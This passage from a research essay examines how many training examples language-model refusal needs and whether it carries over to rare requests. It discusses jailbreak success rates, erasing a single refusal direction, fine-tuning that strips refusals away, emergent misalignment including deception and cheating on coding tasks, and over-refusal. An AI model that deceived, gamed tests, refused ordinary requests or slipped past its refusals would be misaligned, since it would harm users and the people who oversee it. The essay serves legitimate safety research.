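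Real users also send many different requests, each with its own chance pᵢ of a harmful answer. The chance of at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few requests with a high pᵢ often account for most of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest pᵢ in a collection grows predictably with the collection's size. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest pᵢ among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But they assumed that the later requests came from the same source as the earlier ones, and an attacker who learns from each failure breaks that assumption.

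### When an opponent chooses the cases

The online essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives, as its first reason for planning around the worst case, that someone may be working against you. If that person knew nothing about a model's weaknesses and tried ordinary requests at random, a missing mass of one in a million would still give good protection, because finding a failure would take about a million tries. A hint about where to look shortens the search, and anyone who hears of the first success needs only one try. If one request in a thousand then took the newly discovered form, the model's failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, even though the model hadn't changed.

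The 1/i² model has infinitely many kinds, so no finite number of examples covers them all. Against an opponent who can find any gap, only transfer could make the trained model safe. This makes it harder to argue that only the standard matters, because under a strict enough standard even a small weakness in transfer becomes a failure.

Some skills, such as filtering spam and detecting malicious software, also face opponents, but most do not. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes reliability (performing a service under stated conditions) from safety (freedom from intolerable harm) and security (protection against threats, including hostile people). People usually want only reliability from a skill, but they want all three from a refusal. The "standard" in this view therefore includes the failure rate, who chooses the cases, and how often they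 can try.

Theorists have studied how much extra data is needed for *adversarial robustness*, the ability to classify an input correctly after an opponent has changed it slightly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared two standards for the same task. Each input is a list of d numbers from one of two classes, with so much noise that any single number is only weak evidence of the class. A learner can still classify 99% of new inputs correctly after seeing one example, because the noise mostly cancels out over the whole list.

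An opponent who can shift every number by up to ε can choose the shifts so that they all exploit the learner's errors and add up instead of cancelling. Unless ε is very small, a constant times ε²√d examples are then enough for 99% accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better, since every method is close to guessing with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples. If the inputs become a hundred times longer, the robust learner needs roughly ten times as many examples, while the ordinary learner still needs one. Both learners have the same task and data, so the difference comes entirely from the standard.

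Not every kind of data requires the extra examples. In a second model, each number is either +1 or −1. A learner that first rounds every number to the nearer of the two erases any shift smaller than 1, and it again needs only one example. Experiments on images were also mixed. Networks needed many more images to reach the same accuracy when an opponent could alter them. On a standard set of small colour photographs, a network trained to resist such changes classified its training images almost perfectly even when they were altered, but it classified only 47% of altered new images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. On handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, a rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed.

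Later theory qualified the result in other ways. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, separated robustness into giving the right answer and giving the same answer after a small change. Checking for the same answer requires no labels, so much of the extra data can be unlabeled. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models more data at first widens the gap between robust and ordinary learners, and narrows it only later. A gap measured at one amount of data may therefore not predict the gap at another. All these results concern small changes to an input, and a request in an unfamiliar language is a much larger change. They show that a standard can increase the amount of data needed, but they do not estimate the increase for refusal.

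Even if safety is only skill under a stricter standard, making a model more capable may not make it safe. The forum post *the special case fallacy* argues that improving the average and improving the worst case are separate problems that compete for the same resources, and points out that making networks more robust generally makes them less capable. One suggested reason is that a network can store more concepts by letting them overlap, which improves its average performance but creates interference between concepts that an attacker can exploit.

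### Whether transfer could still differ

A large number of examples needed for coverage could result from weak transfer or a strict standard, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. In the formula, it depends only on the ratio (1 − t)/ε, where t measures transfer and ε is the standard. Suppose a skill transfers to nine in ten missing cases and is allowed to fail 1% of the time, so that it needs about 48 examples, while refusal needs 4,800. Refusal might transfer just as well but have to meet a limit of 0.1%, or it might have the same 1% limit and no transfer at all.

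Very large differences in the number of examples needed are more informative. In this example, even a complete lack of transfer could make refusal need only 100 times as many examples as the skill, whereas tightening the standard can raise the number without limit. If refusal needed a million times as many, the standard would have to explain part of the difference.

Novikov showed that three different mechanisms produce power-law curves of the same shape, and warned against inferring a learner's inner workings from such curves. A developer may therefore be unable to identify the mechanism even from the whole curve of failures against number of examples.

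Some evidence already comes close to comparing skill and refusal under one standard. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused less often on average in rare languages. A worst-case standard cannot explain a drop in an average. The drop shows that refusal transfers imperfectly, though the models' skills may also be worse in those languages. Slutzky and colleagues found that agents trained with safe teachers lost more accuracy on new tasks than other agents did. The standard cannot explain this either, because the same measure of error applied to both groups, but the extra complexity of the safety rules might.

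## The view that safe behaviour is cheap to teach

If pretraining has already taught a model to recognise harm, safety fine-tuning may only have to teach it to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. Small data sets teach models to refuse familiar harmful requests, and supporters of this view expect refusal to generalise to rare cases at least as well as a capability would.

### Why judging may be easier than doing

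The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the general case in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), whose title reverses the claim Soares had defended. Its central premise is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it.

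When developers train a model on human preferences, they often use a *reward model*, which scores answers. It can be a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model, and it gets little of the training effort. A network that small has to rely on what the large model already represents. The large model plausibly learned about human values from pretraining text, because people write about their values constantly.

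Millidge adds that uncertainty is less of a problem for a judge than for an agent. A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad, usually with little harm, but an agent that is unsure how to repair an engine still has to find out. A model that applied the judge's rule to refusal would decline any request it did not understand. This would lead to over-refusal, and the rule works only if the model notices that it is unsure. It would still answer a harmful request that it confidently misread as harmless.

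A standard argument from learning theory shows how much this could save. Suppose pretraining has given a model N internal features, one of which marks harmful requests perfectly, and safety fine-tuning keeps only features that agree with every example. A feature that is wrong on more than a share ε of requests will agree with n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that any such feature survives is at most N(1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below 5% once

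n ≥ ln(20N)/ε

With two million features, the developer needs about 1,750 examples for a failure rate of 1% and 17.5 million for one in a million. For the same rates, the learner that had to see every kind of case in the 1/i² model needed 4,800 and 480 billion examples. But the calculation assumes that the right feature exists. If pretraining left the model with only features that roughly track harm, no number of examples would bring failures below the error rate of the best one.

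The calculation also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the examples. Millidge acknowledges the related weakness that a reward model may have blind spots, which another model could find if it were trained hard to get high scores. People who search for jailbreaks do something similar by hand.

### How both sides could be right

Millidge and Soares may be describing different systems. Someone with no idea how to make a new plague can still object to making one, so people's preferences already cover things that nobody can do. An AI system that learned those preferences would have guidance about actions well beyond its abilities, and it could ask when unsure. This argument is strongest while people supervise the system closely and can respond to whatever it discovers.

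Soares's argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning on its own. Such a system would produce ideas, keep those that worked and build on them, as scientists do. Each discovery would give it options its trainers had never considered. The main question is whether a motive such as obedience would survive such large changes in the system's understanding of the world. Optimists reply that developers can inspect a system and try to give it explicit goals, which evolution could not do with humans. Nobody has tested this on a system that learns without limit.

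A chatbot that answers requests with fixed weights is much closer to Millidge's case, so the possibility of runaway learning is little reason to expect its refusals to transfer badly. Narrow training data might still be a reason to expect this.

### Bad conduct from narrow examples

Some of the best evidence that a few examples can change a model's behaviour broadly comes from experiments that made models behave worse. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence to someone who wanted money quickly. This effect is known as *emergent misalignment*.

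*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect is not just a loss of refusals. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, which gives a model no bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

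They looked for that representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Of 2.1 million features, the one that most influenced misalignment corresponded to what they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. The narrow training had apparently strengthened a kind of character the models had already learned in pretraining. This supports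 the premise that fine-tuning can select from what pretraining has taught.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

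Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 60% of tests before training and 80% afterwards would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, between 0.197 and 0.306 for five other models, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models that learned good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of capability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen's score may be low because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture.

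The spread was also uneven across behaviours. Deception rose in every model, while answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found, in experiments on artificial tasks, that misalignment spread more from tasks a model had learned well than from those it had learned poorly. If good conduct follows the same pattern, training on familiar subjects would affect the model's other behaviour most, and examples of rare cases that it barely understands would teach it little about anything else.

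Emergent misalignment is limited as evidence about refusal for two reasons. First, researchers count it as a strong effect when a feature produces bad answers 62% of the time, but a model that refused only 62% of harmful requests would not be safe enough. Second, emergent misalignment mostly involves harmful answers to harmless questions, whereas refusal concerns harmful requests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found little sign of it when they gave a misaligned model a standard test of harmful requests. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, no model's average refusal rate changed by more than about six percentage points.

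### Whether good conduct spreads too

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in the opposite direction in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations about health that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. They gave exact scores for four of these tests, where the best possible score is 1.

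| Test | Ordinary training | With health conversations | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | 72% |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 31% |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 23% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 17% |

The improvement in general misalignment was small enough to be chance. The other improvements are real transfer, since conversations about health contain no coding tasks to cheat on. But the figures in the last column are far from the 99.9% transfer that would make a very strict standard practical, and the model still did badly on the coding test. The 5% is a share of a large training run, so it could still be many examples.

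A broader version of the experiment used conversations on many subjects. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on ten representative tests. The gains from the broader training therefore came from the conduct it rewarded, not from familiarity with the topics. The broader training also raised refusals in everyday chats from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals do not explain most of the gains, because the model still improved on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

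If a few examples can give a model a good disposition, a few others may remove it. Betley and colleagues caused misalignment with 6,000 examples of insecure code, about a twentieth of the number of safety prompts in Olmo's supervised fine-tuning, though Olmo is a different model. Wang and colleagues removed this kind of misalignment with only 200 harmless examples.

Rao and colleagues at first needed even fewer examples. They trained a model on risky financial advice, and it recovered within about 40 examples of safe advice. It also stayed aligned when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the risky advice could misalign the model again. The number of examples needed to repair a model may therefore partly reflect features of the text unrelated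 to values, such as length.

One reason safe behaviour takes few examples to teach or to undo may be that neither kind of training erases much. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice also weakens, but does not erase, features associated with a helpful assistant, and that reactivating some of them makes a misaligned model behave well again.

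Broad training in good conduct may last longer. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. Scores on alignment questions fell by 0.46 for a model with no reinforcement learning and by 0.07 for one that had received the broad training. The first model had received neither this training nor ordinary reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

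The fact that a little further training can undo safe behaviour matters most for models that outsiders can retrain. A person who can only send requests to a chatbot cannot change its weights, so this fragility does not explain why an unusual request gets past its refusals.

### Refusal as a simple switch

The activity inside a model at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a *direction* is one particular way for all those numbers to change together. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction largely controlled refusal in each chat model in the study. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely lost the ability to refuse when the researchers removed activity along that direction, and models refused harmless requests when the researchers added activity along it.

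A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), complicates this. It compared 11 sets of refusals, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacked an ability, or because a request was unclear. The sets had distinct directions, and some components of refusal survived when the researchers removed others. Yet adding activity along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which suggests that the refusals share a core and vary in style.

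If harmful requests in every language and on every topic activate the same mechanism, a developer does not have to teach refusal again for each combination of language and topic, which would help the model refuse in rare cases. But anything that weakens this mechanism weakens refusal on every topic at once. Refusal can also fail on particular kinds of request even when the mechanism is intact, if those requests activate it too weakly.

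In an example with invented numbers, a model refuses whenever its internal signal of harm exceeds 2. The signal averages 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The model then answers 2.3% of harmful requests and refuses 2.3% of harmless ones. In a rare language where harmful requests produce an average signal of only 2.5, it answers 31% of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would cut that to 2.3%, but the model would then refuse 31% of harmless requests.

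More examples in common languages would do little for this model, because its switch already works in those languages. Examples in the rare language could help by strengthening the signal. The number of examples needed to cover rare languages would then depend on whether strengthening the signal in one language also strengthened it in others.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The main objection to this view is that a model may know what is harmful and still do it. Millidge's premises mostly concern whether a model can understand and judge human values. Bushnaq accepts that models may understand what their supervisors want, but still expects alignment to generalize badly. Millidge also admits to not fully understanding how to make values determine what an agent does.

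Refusal research gives an example of the gap. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Aziz and colleagues found something similar in rare languages, although the signal of harm was weaker there.

How much training a model needs to refuse the harmful requests it recognises depends on how the link between recognition and refusal fails. If the link is weak in the same way for all unusual requests, a modest number of varied examples, or training on the reasons for refusing, might strengthen it everywhere. If it fails differently in each language and format, a developer would have to fix each failure separately, and safety would need many rare-case examples even though the model could already detect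 the harm.

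## How many examples refusal needs on familiar requests

If a model already recognises harm, a small number of examples should be enough to teach it to refuse similar harmful requests. Researchers can check this with a *learning curve*, which plots the failure rate against the number of training examples. Curves for refusal fall steeply at first, then flatten at rates that would be excellent for most skills but are too high for the most dangerous requests. Most of these tests use requests similar to the training examples, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request.

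### The first few thousand examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B, a base model, on 20,000 general instructions, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples mixed in. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness, as scored by another model, began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Scores on general tests did not fall. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B gave similar results.

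Adding more examples made the model too cautious with harmless requests. With 2,000, it gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Models trained on examples phrased as questions ("How do I …?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to …") more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. Refusal therefore did not fully transfer from questions to instructions, even though both are ordinary ways of asking for the same thing.

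Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, measured the curve at lower failure rates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 52,000 general instructions, which taught it to follow instructions but not to refuse. They then added safety examples from a public data set and tested the model on 2,000 other harmful prompts from the same data set and 500 harmless prompts that look harmful.

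| Safety examples | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Going from 600 to 1,000 examples removed nearly two thirds of the unsafe answers, and the next 800 removed less than a third of the rest. A rate of 0.70% represents only 14 unsafe answers, so chance could explain the differences between the last few rows. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had essentially converged by about 1,000 examples.

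Whether that is good enough depends on the required failure rate. For a limit of 1%, covering these familiar requests takes about 1,000 examples. For a limit of 0.01%, the number needed is unclear. Between 1,000 and 1,800 examples, failures fell roughly as n^(−0.6). If they kept falling at that pace, reaching 0.01% would take about two million examples, but if they have levelled off, no number would be enough. A test of 2,000 prompts is too small to distinguish these cases, because a model that passed every prompt could still have a true failure rate of about 0.15%.

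Larger data sets bring modest gains. Li and colleagues compared training on 2,400 random examples from this data set with training on all 19,000 or so. The average unsafe rate on six safety tests from other sources was 2.3% with the smaller set and 2.0% with the full one.

### Choosing the examples

In the 1/i² model, a developer who can choose which kinds of case to cover needs far fewer examples than one who draws them at random. Experiments on refusal show a similar but smaller advantage. Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside a Llama model that are active more often on safety data than on ordinary text. They picked prompts that covered as many of these features as possible for their length. After training on 1,200 of these prompts, a model had an average unsafe rate of 8.9% on the six tests, compared with 13.1% after training on 1,200 random prompts from the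 same source. These rates are higher than those above partly because the training was much lighter. Prompts chosen to cover as few features as possible did about as badly as random ones.

The chosen prompts may help because they include rare kinds of harm that a random sample misses. As a rough check, Li and colleagues had another AI model label which features concern safety. Their 1,200 chosen safety examples activated 91.7% of those features, while a random set of the same size activated 70.8%.

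In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested the widest range of data sizes. They used preference training on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that already refused most plain harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate of one standard jailbreak. The training pairs came from a public collection of 63,094. They also made a filtered set of 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer.

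| Preference pairs | Attack success, original pairs | Attack success, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Increasing the number of original pairs from 10,000 to 63,094 only halved the attack success rate. At that pace, a developer would need hundreds of millions of original pairs to reach 0.3%, the rate achieved with 5,406 filtered pairs. One likely reason is that a pair in which both answers are safe, or both are unsafe, teaches a model little about when to refuse.

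The comparison has some weaknesses. Guan and colleagues kept the training schedule fixed, so larger data sets also meant more training steps. They ran each setting above 200 pairs only once. The test had about 313 requests, so 0.3% is a single success. But filtering made such a large difference that a raw count of examples is a poor measure of how much safety training a model has had.

Selecting examples helps in reasoning models too, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that training on 40,000 safety examples reduced attack success to between 1.0% and 2.5%, and that 700 selected examples did about as well. Other selection methods needed more examples for a similar result, with 5,616 when a language model judged them and 21,566 when simple rules did.

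A few examples may also be enough because earlier training has already taught the model to refuse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that refused almost every harmful request. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised attack success to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The models still had an internal signal for refusal, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it in the last layers. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that models with earlier safety training needed only a single example to recover fully.

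These experiments measure how many examples it takes to restore refusals that a model had already learned. Teaching them in the first place probably takes many more. The experiments also directly compare refusal with a skill after the same further training, and refusal was far more fragile. That is a reason to repeat safety training after other fine-tuning, but it does not show that the repeated training must cover more rare cases.

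### How many labels a detector needs

A refusal curve could flatten because the model fails to recognise the remaining harmful requests. Experiments isolate that problem with a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. A probe doesn't refuse requests, so its learning curve measures how easily people can build a detector from what the model represents.

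In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The probes were already nearly perfect with 32 labels on some public safety data sets, so Wu and Wei built six harder ones covering false statements, flattery, breaches of content policies, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each consists of pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, a request about printing banknotes might be paired with an otherwise identical one about printing stage money.

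A probe's error, E, is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful example below a randomly chosen harmless one. An error of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an error of 0 is perfect. In the data set on false statements, "harmful" means false.

With a million labels, the error came close to a floor that depended on the size of the language model. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 family of models, the floor was

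E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size multiplies the floor by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86.

With fewer labels, the error is somewhere between 0.5 and the floor. The whole distance is 0.5 − E(N), and the fraction of it that remains after D labels is B/(B + D√N), where B is 3,400. The formula for the error is therefore

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N)

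For a model with 7 billion parameters and a probe with 10,000 labels, the calculation is as follows:

- The floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.098.
- The distance from guessing to the floor is 0.5 − 0.098, or 0.402.
- D√N is 10,000 × 2.65, or about 26,500, so the fraction remaining is 3,400/29,900, or about 0.114.
- The error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114, or about 0.14.

A hundred times as many labels would reduce the error to about 0.10, almost exactly the floor. A larger model would help more. The formula predicts an error of about 0.08 for a model with 72 billion parameters and only 10,000 labels, which is lower than the smaller model could reach however many labels it had.

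Larger models also approach their floors with fewer labels. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the probe for the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance to its floor, while the probe for the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. The shared formula gives about 4,800 and 400, so it is only approximate. The same kind of formula fitted other model families with different constants, and B was only 400 for the newer Qwen3.5 family.

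The argument that safety training needs few examples assumes that pretraining leaves the model with a feature that marks harm perfectly, and the floor casts doubt on that assumption. A more capable model may have better features, so on this evidence greater capability should make harm easier to recognise and reduce the number of examples needed, even if it also lets the model understand more kinds of unusual request.

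But a probe's error floor is not a floor for refusal, because safety fine-tuning can change the model's activity and may create better features, while a probe can only read the activity already there. The error also measures how well a probe ranks pairs of deliberately similar texts, not how often a model would give a harmful answer in use.

### Small data sets for skills

Researchers have also found that small data sets can bring out skills. According to Li and colleagues' summary of *LIMA* (2023), 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model into a strong assistant. In 2025, *s1: Simple test-time scaling* reported a similar result for reasoning, with 1,000 worked problems. A natural explanation is that pretraining had already taught most of the skill and fine-tuning only drew it out. People who argue that safety training needs little data say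 refusal works the same way.

Developers who wanted better reasoning used far more than 1,000 examples. *OpenThoughts* (2025) describes a set of 1.2 million examples that beat other reasoning data sets on a range of mathematics, programming and science tests. Scores tended to rise with the amount of data, though unevenly. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes seven sets of mathematics and programming examples, ranging in size from 36,000 to 2.2 million. The model in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) was fine-tuned on about 8.3 million examples, including 3.5 million in mathematics and 3.2 million in programming. By comparison, Olmo's supervised fine-tuning used about 110,000 safety prompts.

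On familiar cases, refusal does not seem to need more examples than skill does, and developers often use far fewer. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that gave unsafe answers to no more than 1% of familiar harmful prompts after about 1,000 examples. Meta's own chat version of the same Llama model still got 14% of a set of school mathematics problems wrong, and 43% of a harder set.

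This comparison favours refusal, because declining a request takes one correct decision while solving a problem can take many correct steps. The extra data also served different purposes, since developers of reasoning models mostly add examples to help the models solve harder problems, not to reduce failures on easy ones. None of these studies measured how many more examples would reduce errors on school mathematics from 1% to 0.01%, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about safety training. The results do count against the simpler claim that refusal needs more examples than skill at every failure rate.

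### The price in over-refusal

A curve of unsafe answers does not show over-refusal, which can rise sharply as unsafe answers fall. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and gave it no examples of harmless requests. The model's average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its rate of false refusals on 250 harmless requests rose from 2% to 74%.

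The bell-curve example, with its threshold for refusal, offers a way to judge whether training has taught a model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests or has only made it more cautious. The *separation* between the average signals for harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations, is

z(share of harmful requests handled safely) + z(share of harmless requests answered)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves the separation the same. The table applies this formula to published results. The separations are comparable only within a study, because the tests differ.

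| Study and training | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| López-Ávila and colleagues: before training | 26.26% | 2.0% | 2.7 |
| López-Ávila and colleagues: refusals only | 0.14% | 74.0% | 2.3 |
| Li and colleagues: 1,200 harmful prompts | 0.85% | 12.0% | 3.6 |
| Li and colleagues: the same plus 1,200 harmless prompts | 1.10% | 1.4% | 4.5 |

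By this measure, Qwen3-8B became slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones after training on 40,000 examples of refusal, so the whole improvement in safety could have come from a lower threshold for refusing. Real signals may not follow bell curves, so the exact values matter less than the direction of the change. López-Ávila and colleagues also concluded that the gain in safety could not be separated from the rise in false refusals.

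Harmless examples had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues added 1,200 harmless prompts that a safety-trained model tended to flag as harmful, each with a helpful answer. False refusals fell from 12% to 1.4%, while unsafe answers rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%. López-Ávila and colleagues got a similar result when they added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of harmful political requests. On new pairs of harmful and harmless political requests, false refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The separation rose from 1.8 to 2.9.

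A count of the safety examples a model needs should therefore include harmless ones, which made up half of Li and colleagues' final data set. Harmless requests also come in many rare kinds. On five other tests of over-refusal, the Llama model trained on that data set still refused 28% of harmless requests on average, and 52% on the hardest test. A developer who collects rare harmful cases may also have to collect the rare harmless cases that resemble them.

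The number of examples needed depends partly on how developers write the answers. *Refuse without Refusal* describes fine-tuning two base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. When the safety answers opened with a formulaic refusal and then explained it, as is usual, the models complied with 1–2% of the harmful requests in a standard test but failed to answer 51–61% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. When the answers contained only the explanation, the models failed to answer 25–29% of the harmless requests and complied with 2–4% of the harmful ones. When the explanation also named the requested action, those figures were 17–20% and 4–6%. The formulaic opening seems to train models to react to alarming words, so better answers can partly substitute for more examples.

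The effect on false refusals also varies between models. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, preference training on the same 5,406 filtered pairs raised false refusals from 47.6% to 69.2% in the small Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about five times as large, false refusals fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%, and neither of the two jailbreaks tested ever succeeded. The study included only three models, so it is unclear whether size or something else caused the difference.

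Safety examples can also damage a model's skills. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model worse at reasoning, and that more safety data increased the loss. Refining the examples to fit the model's own way of writing preserved its reasoning. On one data set, this also reduced harmful answers to 4.8%, from 17.1% with the unrefined examples.

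## Whether refusal carries over to unfamiliar kinds of request

About a thousand safety training examples can reduce harmful answers to familiar requests to around 1%. The dispute about rare cases concerns how a model responds to kinds of request unlike any of those examples. Researchers test this either by giving a finished model harmful requests in forms that its safety training probably left out, or by training a model themselves and withholding some kinds of request. The results vary widely. Some models refuse much less often when only the wording around a request changes. In one experiment, however, training on 15 plainly worded harmful examples greatly improved refusal of eight kinds of jailbreak that the training had left out.

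### What a fair test has to measure

A model can give a harmful answer only if it understands the request. If it understands a share u of the requests in some unfamiliar form, and refuses a share q of those it understands, then

share of harmful answers = u × (1 − q)

Suppose a model understands 20% of harmful requests in a rare language. It refuses half of those and answers the rest, so the attack success rate is 10%. If further training teaches it to understand 80%, and it still refuses half of those, the rate rises to 40%. Judging by that rate alone, refusal would seem much worse, although only the model's skill had changed. A test of transfer therefore has to measure skill and refusal on the same unfamiliar inputs.

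In the unusual form that Wei and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed much safer than GPT-4, mostly because it could read so few of the requests. Only three of its 32 answers were clear, and one of those was harmful, so its refusals may have been no more reliable than GPT-4's. (Three answers are too few to tell.)

A fair comparison also needs a form of request that is as unfamiliar from the capability training data as from the safety data, which is harder to arrange. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) describes an artificial test in which two command words stand for the same operation, and safety fine-tuning uses only one of them. The other word stands in for a language or format that the model can process but has never seen in its safety data. The test shows whether refusal carries over from one known form to another, but not whether refusal transfers less well than skill,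 because the model already knows both words and its skill does not have to transfer. The agents that Slutzky and colleagues trained provide a better comparison on this point, since the safe and the ordinary agents faced the same new tasks.

### Finished models and altered requests

Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, gave 13 chat models 1,442 harmful requests, first in plain words and then in six common kinds of jailbreak. They also repeated the jailbreaks with an added instruction reminding the model of its role as an AI assistant. The table shows how often some of the models gave harmful answers.

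| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00% | 13.56% | 6.57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.00% | 23.58% | 15.97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.08% | 7.37% | 4.85% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.07% | 39.55% | 18.63% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.70% | 47.07% | 26.40% |
| Average of all 13 | 0.8% | 23.5% | 13.6% |

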